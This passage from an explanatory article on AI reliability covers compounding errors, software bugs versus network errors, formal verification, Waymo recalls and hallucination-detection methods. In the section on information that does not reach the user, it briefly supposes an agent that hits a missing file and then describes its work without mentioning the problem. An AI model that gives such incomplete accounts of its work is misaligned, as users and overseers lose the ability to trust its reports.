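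The ratio of 1/70 is calculated from a model, and the true ratio for a given agent may be smaller. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require hundreds of short tasks and a grader that is wrong on far fewer than 1% of them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that models could do almost perfectly at first. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps. In the main experiment, the models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

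All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models gave correct totals for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

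Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just old errors being carried forward. They considered two possible explanations, that the growing length of the text made the task harder and that the model's own mistakes in that text made further mistakes more likely.

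To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's previous answers. When all of those answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. The text was the same length in each case, so the errors must have caused the extra decline.

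Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The experiment establishes the effect but doesn't test this explanation. Larger models were no less susceptible to self-conditioning.

Models trained to reason before they answer largely avoided the problem. Their accuracy did not depend on the errors in the record, and they could carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best model managed 432. These models date from 2025, and current ones can probably carry out more steps.

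This evidence only partly supports LeCun's argument. In models that answer at once, errors compound faster than the formula predicts, because e rises after each mistake. But this effect mostly disappears in reasoning models, which also write one token at a time, so it can't be an unavoidable consequence of writing text that way. The experiment is also narrow. Adding up a list has a clear procedure and a single right answer at every turn, whereas a programmer's mistaken idea about what a piece of software does may affect hours of work without ever appearing as a wrong number.

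### Accuracy and reliability in agents

More accurate models aren't always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, using 12 measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, the ability to predict their own failures, and the harm they do when they fail. To measure robustness, for example, they changed date formats or renamed a software tool's settings and calculated how much of the agent's accuracy remained.

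Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how it differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its runs at task t, its score over T tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 scores 1 for consistency. An agent that solves each task on 80% of its attempts has the same accuracy but scores 0.36. The consistent agent is easier to use because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

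Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from all the leading companies scored similarly, so Rabanser and colleagues see a plateau across the industry. The consistency formula may contribute to this plateau. When an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score on that task falls from 0.64 to zero, even though the newer agent is better. Progress on hard tasks can therefore hold the score down until success becomes routine. The formula can't fully explain the plateau, since the overall score also covers robustness and prediction of failures.

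Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Humanity's First Exam* and the half-life model have no separate measure of harm, so a misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and adds recoverability to the things to measure in systems that act on the outside world.

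American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is a half-life of about 79,000 years if the hazard is constant. An agent whose mistakes are nearly all minor and reversible needs to meet such a strict standard only for the few kinds of mistake that nobody can undo.

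## How software defects differ from the errors of a trained network

Developers can't count on finding the cause of a trained network's mistake and removing it for good. They expect to do this when an ordinary program makes a serious mistake, although they don't always succeed. Decades of software updates have taught the public to expect such fixes, so people who see a chatbot or a driverless car go wrong often assume that somebody can fix the bug.

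### A defect in a program

Suppose a clinic's online form rejects a patient born on February 29, 2000. A developer enters the same date and gets the same rejection every time. She follows the program step by step until she reaches the line that decides which years are leap years. It accepts years divisible by 4 and rejects those divisible by 100, but it leaves out the exception for years divisible by 400. She adds the exception and writes a regression test, a short program that enters February 29, 2000 and reports an error if the form rejects it. The test runs after every later change, so the defect can't come back unnoticed.

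In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram traces a defect in a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a few rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. The machine seems to add one to any number, but when given 7 it returns 9. Its head moves left along the binary digits to carry the one, and on the way back it writes wrong digits whenever the number ends in 111. Knowing the cause, Wolfram can list every other number that triggers the failure, starting with 15, 23 and 31.

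### The same mistake in a network

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether February 29, 2000 existed, and it says no. A developer who asks the same question may get the right answer, because the chatbot samples its replies. She sees the mistake twice in ten attempts, and more often if she leaves out the question mark.

Finding the cause is harder still. The program that runs the network does little more than multiply and add, which it does correctly, and none of its code deals with leap years. The answer depends on the weights, and in many designs nearly every weight helps produce every token, whatever the topic. The mistake may have come from the training text, but nobody can read all of it. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training, has about 11 trillion words, which would take some 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

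The developer can still train the network on correct answers about leap years. A model with a single layer shows why this has side effects. Its output for an input x is the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights, written w·x. The smallest change to the weights that raises this output by an amount e is

$$\Delta w = e\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert^{2}}$$

and the same change moves the output for any other input z by

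$$e\,\frac{x\cdot z}{\lVert x\rVert^{2}}$$

If the fraction is 0.8, the output for z moves by 80% of the correction, whether or not it was wrong. This overlap is what makes learning possible, because a correction about the year 2000 can also correct the answer about 2400. But it can also spoil the answer about 1900, which really wasn't a leap year. In a network with many layers the effects are harder to predict. (Researchers have developed methods for editing a single fact in the weights, but these methods must deal with side effects too.)

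A regression test is also less useful for a trained network. If the chatbot now answers the original question correctly 100 times in a row, the developer still knows little about how it will answer the question in other words or in the middle of a long conversation. Companies therefore test a new version on thousands of questions and compare its scores with the old version's. A version with a better average may still get some questions wrong that the old one got right.

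Wolfram points out that a program always does what it does, so it can have a bug only relative to a separate statement of what it should do. Nobody has a complete statement of that kind for most of a chatbot's work. Developers can specify the right answer to a leap-year question because the calendar has exact rules, but they can't specify the right reply to everyone who asks for advice about a job.

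In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers about how they debug networks. One had found that a network was especially bad at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. Having identified a group of inputs rather than a faulty weight, the researcher collected more data containing such names and retrained the network. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often reveal a problem without helping people understand its cause.

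Four interviews are limited evidence, and the study also describes some conventional debugging. One participant checked the largest and smallest values in each layer of a network, found that numbers in the middle layers were growing out of control, and fixed the failure by rescaling them. Another blamed most early failures on badly formatted input. Programmers can often find such faults in the usual way because the faults lie in the training procedure or the surrounding code.

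### Ordinary software is less tidy than this

Developers can make a network's output more repeatable by always taking the most probable token or by fixing the starting point of the random number generator. A small source of variation remains because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different replies. After he rewrote the arithmetic so that the size of the group didn't matter, all 1,000 replies were identical.

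A developer can study a repeatable failure for as long as she likes, but the network may still give a different answer when the input changes slightly, even by an extra comma.

Some defects in ordinary programs are just as elusive. A program may fail only when two of its parts run in a particular order. Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that about a third of the defects in the company's large software products would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a defect barely improves reliability and may introduce a worse one, so companies have good reason to leave some known defects alone.

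Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in the early 1950s, shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program computes what it should. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program correctly adds one to a number. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then adds one to its input. The new program is correct exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that this is impossible.

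Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. It also doesn't apply to an image classifier of fixed size, which always finishes and accepts only a finite number of images. In principle, a computer could run the classifier on every possible image, but even at 32 × 32 pixels there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸, far too many to test.

### Proving that a program is correct

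Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input. Wolfram gives a small example with a Turing machine that adds one to a binary number. If the number ends in a 0 followed by m ones, the machine must turn the 0 into a 1 and the ones into 0s. A finite proof covers infinitely many inputs by showing that the machine does this when m is zero, and that if it works for one value of m, it also works for the next.

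The best-known large example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C code meet a specification of everything the core should do. A proof checker confirmed each step. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the code. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler were correct.

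A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and an error in it can break a correct program. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's early errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After those were fixed, they tested its development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

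There is strong evidence that proofs prevent real defects, but the remaining defects tend to occur at the edges of what the proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was an error in the proved protocol logic. Most were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

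### Proving things about a network

Researchers can also prove statements about trained networks. A ReLU unit either passes a number on or replaces it with zero, and for any fixed combination of these choices, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. In 2017, Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, a method that rules out most combinations without checking each one. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 units each, designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state exact requirements. For example, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks met some requirements and found inputs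 that violated others.

Larger networks need quicker methods that calculate a range of possible values for each unit. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a method that uses only the ranges must allow for 0.4 − 0.6 and 0.6 − 0.4, so it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width builds up over many layers until the method can't prove anything.

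By 2026, the length-preserving layers that Hu and colleagues use had made it possible to certify image classifiers with roughly 150,000 times as many weights as one of the aircraft networks, but the guarantee is much narrower than seL4's. It covers small changes to one particular image and does not show whether the classifier is right about the next image. Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a network. A chatbot's truthfulness is even harder to define exactly.

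Proofs about neural networks can have gaps too. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that some verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while the network runs on rounded numbers, and they constructed inputs that caused errors in networks the verifier had declared safe. Engineers can also leave the network unverified and surround it with a small verified program that, for instance, cuts a robot's speed whenever a person is within two metres, whatever the network outputs. The program can protect people only when its sensor detects them.

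### How much testing can show

Without a proof, developers of programs and networks alike must rely on testing. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

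A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that confirming very low failure rates by testing would take impractically long. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Having separate teams write several versions doesn't reduce the testing needed, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much.

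Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a perfect record says about the future. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it survives another s hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof of correctness or a very simple design.

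These calculations assume that the tests resemble later use. One of Wolfram's Turing machines correctly adds one to every number from 0 to 62, then turns 63 into 72. It would pass 63 tests in a row and fail the next, because the earlier tests included nothing like that input.

The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. A developer who changes the leap-year line in an ordinary program can often show that the change doesn't affect the billing code, so the old test results for billing still count. Further training may shift every weight in a network, so earlier test results may no longer hold. A programmer can also choose tests that exercise each branch of the code, so that one test stands in for many inputs that follow the same path. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to group the inputs of a large network.

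### Malfunction and insufficient performance

Two international standards for road vehicles make a distinction that fits trained networks well. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which an electrical or electronic system departs from its design, for example because a chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera, or a classifier may fail to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard. It also covers incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse.

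The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazards, developers can improve the system or restrict where it operates. They look for unknown hazards through test drives and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't require them to show that no hazards remain, which would take more testing than they could do.

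### Waymo's recalls

In November 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

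The other recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Calculating an error rate from these eleven incidents would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

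Waymo had already issued one fix for a very similar problem. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo told the US road safety regulator that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). All the affected cars had new software by June 29, a little over three months before the autumn incidents began.

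The filings don't show whether hand-written code or learned behaviour was at fault. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in the construction-zone filing it submitted on July 2. A failure to recognise a construction zone suggests an error in a trained network, since driverless cars generally use networks to interpret sensor data. The wrong priorities could have come from written rules, training or both. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update, but that doesn't identify the cause, because a software update can also deliver new network weights.

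An earlier recall, over school buses, looks more like an ordinary software defect. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus were then wrongly classified as blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and changed the priorities, and by November 17 every affected car had the new version. These steps closely match the clinic's leap-year repair, but Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

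The repair may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the update. The regulator is reviewing whether the repair was adequate and has not reached a finding. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The later incidents may have had the same cause as the earlier ones, or a different fault may have led to the same behaviour.

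Under ISO 21448, the collision at the hand-directed intersection looks like a gap in the specification or a limit of performance, because no part was reported to have broken. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, argues that such situations depend more on social understanding than on written rules. A car may lose sight of the person directing traffic, or that person may not be a police officer. Hogan expects Waymo to solve these cases one at a time as its cars encounter them. To deal with closed freeway lanes, Waymo has for now stopped driving on freeways. This is the other course the standard allows, and it removes the hazard before anyone has to find its cause.

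## Whether a network can tell when it is wrong

A warning that an answer is probably wrong can prevent harm even if nobody knows the right answer. A chatbot can reply "I don't know", and a driverless car can slow down. The warning must be based on something measurable that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers have mostly studied the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, how much its answers differ when a question is repeated, and patterns in its internal activity.

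### Scoring an error detector

A detector turns a signal into a score for each answer, with higher scores for more doubtful answers. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

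Even a good detector raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 checks them. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 16 of the errors also flags about 160 right answers, so only one flagged answer in eleven is wrong. If the model made 300 errors instead, two-thirds of the answers flagged at the same threshold would be wrong.

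The AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers. A model that assigns 98% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though its confidence is badly calibrated.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which the model calculates anyway. Its main weakness is that a low probability may reflect unusual wording rather than a doubtful fact. Another method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it gives to "false". *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.76, and asking the model did slightly worse, at 0.72. With Qwen3-8B, another small model, asking did much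 better than average token probability (0.77 against 0.67).

People who use a chatbot through a website usually can't see these probabilities, but they can ask how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score:

$$\bar B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

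The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over a set of answers, where p is the model's stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer, who had web access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at 25%. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.173 if it had always claimed to be certain. Its stated doubts therefore carried information about its errors.

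Good calibration on one test may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values from pictures of charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% but was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol stated the same average confidence and was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 89%.

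The audit also included seven questions designed to need five linked look-ups each, with the relevant documents hidden among irrelevant ones. Six leading models answered 38% to 71% of them correctly, though these figures are rough because there were so few questions. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

### Disagreement between samples

A model that gives three different dates for one birthday is probably guessing. A program can look for this kind of disagreement, but it must ignore differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method that does this in three steps:

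1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if, given the question, each implies the other.
3. A program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The last step uses the standard formula for entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

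P(c|x) is the probability that an answer to question x falls in group c. The simplest estimate is the share of sampled answers in that group.

For example, suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and replies "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital is Paris" twice. The entropy of the wordings is 1.03, but the semantic entropy is zero because the answers all mean the same thing, so the variation is not a sign of error. If ten answers about a birthday split five, three and two between July 3rd, June 15th and January 1st, the semantic entropy is also 1.03, which is a warning that the model may be wrong.

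Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with about 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method groups answers by meaning, and this grouping sometimes fails. In one case, some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others gave only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

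Semantic entropy did less well in later tests. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for it on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.76 for plain token probabilities. They didn't repeat the 2024 experiment exactly, since they used newer models, different datasets and five samples instead of ten, but their result means that the original advantage can't be assumed.

### Probes of internal activity

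Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is wrong. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to answers they have already marked as right or wrong, without changing the network itself.

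Most of the best published results come from probes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using the best layer for each dataset. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies a probe to the hidden states of a second model as it processes the answer, so the method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. It reached 0.924 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that were supposed to rely on supplied documents. For medical questions, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports 0.77 to 0.86. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, without repeated sampling.

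Li and colleagues' comparison is more useful for ranking the signals because it tested every detector on the same answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT checks whether a model's other samples contradict its answer, and SAPLMA is a probe.

| Signal | Question answering | Summaries | Computer code | Use of software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
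| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Agreement (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The probe does best in every column, but its training examples came from the same datasets as the test, which gave it an advantage. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that probes and similar detectors performed close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of data. It also attributes most of a leading detector's success on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies errors in that dataset but has nothing to do with truth.

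Near-perfect scores are especially suspect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.997 on HaluEval for a probe of hidden states, while methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance. HaluEval includes false answers that a model generated for the dataset, so the probe may be detecting how such answers are written rather than whether they are false.

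Probes transfer better between models than between tasks. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text also detected made-up names and other made-up details in text from other models.

### Information that does not reach the user

A network's hidden states can contain information about its accuracy that is missing from its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the hidden states that tracks whether the model is right and another that tracks its stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions have a cosine of 1), so stated confidence can change while the accuracy signal stays the same. Using the accuracy signal to adjust stated confidence made it much better calibrated.

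A model could also fail to report an obvious problem. Suppose an agent needs a file that doesn't exist, receives an error message, and then describes its work without mentioning the missing file. A better error detector wouldn't help the user in that case, because the agent would have failed to report the problem, not to detect it.

### When abstaining pays

A model that abstains when its confidence is low makes fewer errors but also gives fewer right answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 1,000 questions and is 95% confident on 500 of them, 80% confident on 300 and 30% confident on 200. If it answers every question, it will give about 775 right answers and make 225 errors. Abstaining on the 200 low-confidence questions would reduce those totals to about 715 right answers and 85 errors.

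| Rule | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 775 | 225 | 22.5% | 100 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 800 | 715 | 85 | 10.6% | 460 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 400 |

The best rule depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

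$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance scores −0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain.

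Ordinary benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which is the same as setting t = 0. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the two chatbots that each knew 60 answers out of 100, the one that guessed scored 64 and the other scored 60. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guesser's 36 errors would lower its score to −44. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

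Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question and using this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset benchmarks that reward guessing. A model could then abstain more or less often depending on the threshold, and testers could check whether it does so correctly. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam, already deduct marks for wrong answers.

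### Scores on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark of factual knowledge that penalises errors. Its 6,000 questions cover subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile when confidence exceeds 50%. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero.

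Scores have risen a long way since then, even though a later version dropped questions that had become too easy. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as both the most accurate model, with 79% of answers right, and the one with the highest net score, 67. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark defines this rate as

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all answers that were not right}}$$

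The rate measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer, counting abstentions and partly right answers as failures. This is different from the model's overall error rate.

We can estimate Fable's hallucination rate from its accuracy and net score. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 79 − 67 = 12% of questions wrong. It abstained or gave a partly right answer on the remaining 9%. Fable therefore gave a wrong answer to about 12/21, or 57%, of the questions it didn't get right. This is its hallucination rate, though the published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Some of the wrong answers were presumably guesses, and others may have been mistakes made with high confidence.

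Gemini got at most about 4% of all questions wrong, even if it got none right, so it made far fewer false statements than Fable, which got 79% right and 12% wrong. But Gemini doesn't have one of the top three net scores, so it can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, fewer than Fable did. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable's net score would be about −29, below the zero that a model gets for answering nothing. A model that knew about the penalty might abstain more often.

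A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Fable's results are labelled "Default Fallback", and another model may have supplied some of the answers. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5 on a different set of benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and those answers counted towards the score.

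### Errors that repeat

Abstention can't prevent an error that the model makes with full confidence. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but he is a footballer. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a model got wrong on all three attempts. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at least two of the three wrong answers agreed in 59% to 77% of cases. On these repeated errors, a detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.55, compared with 0.84 to 0.95 on the rest.

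Darshan and colleagues point out that this gap is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. They still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared the wording or overall meaning of the full responses. Two of the models they tested write by gradually filling in a whole text instead of adding one token at a time. Signals from a single run of this process could still detect the models' repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79.

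Misleading patterns in the training text can cause confident errors. For example, a model that has read about many Japanese baseball players may associate Japanese names with baseball. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of such patterns and tested standard detectors based on confidence, consistency and internal probes. It found that the detectors missed the resulting errors, which were consistent and confident and persisted in larger models.

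### Unfamiliar inputs

Another way to anticipate errors is to detect inputs unlike the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study a classifier that trains on only some categories and must later classify inputs from those categories and flag all others. They ask whether any training method gets close to the best possible result as the training data grows.

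They show that this requires the following condition:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The two terms on the right are the lowest error a classifier h could reach on familiar inputs and the lowest it could reach on unfamiliar ones. The number α is the weight given to the unfamiliar inputs. The condition is that aiming for both at once adds no error.

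A network cannot reliably detect inputs from outside its training categories when they overlap with inputs from inside them. Suppose a program that recognises dog breeds receives a blurry photograph that could show a husky or a wolf. Naming a breed is wrong if the animal is a wolf, and flagging the photograph as unfamiliar is wrong if it is a husky. The better choice depends on how often wolves turn up, which the program can't learn from a training set that contains only dogs. If such overlaps are possible, no method succeeds in every case. Even without overlap, detection is impossible under some conditions.

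Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but their theory also supports detection when unfamiliar images look clearly different from familiar ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results depend on requiring a single amount of data to be enough for every situation, and become positive if the amount may vary.

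### Learning to detect falsehoods

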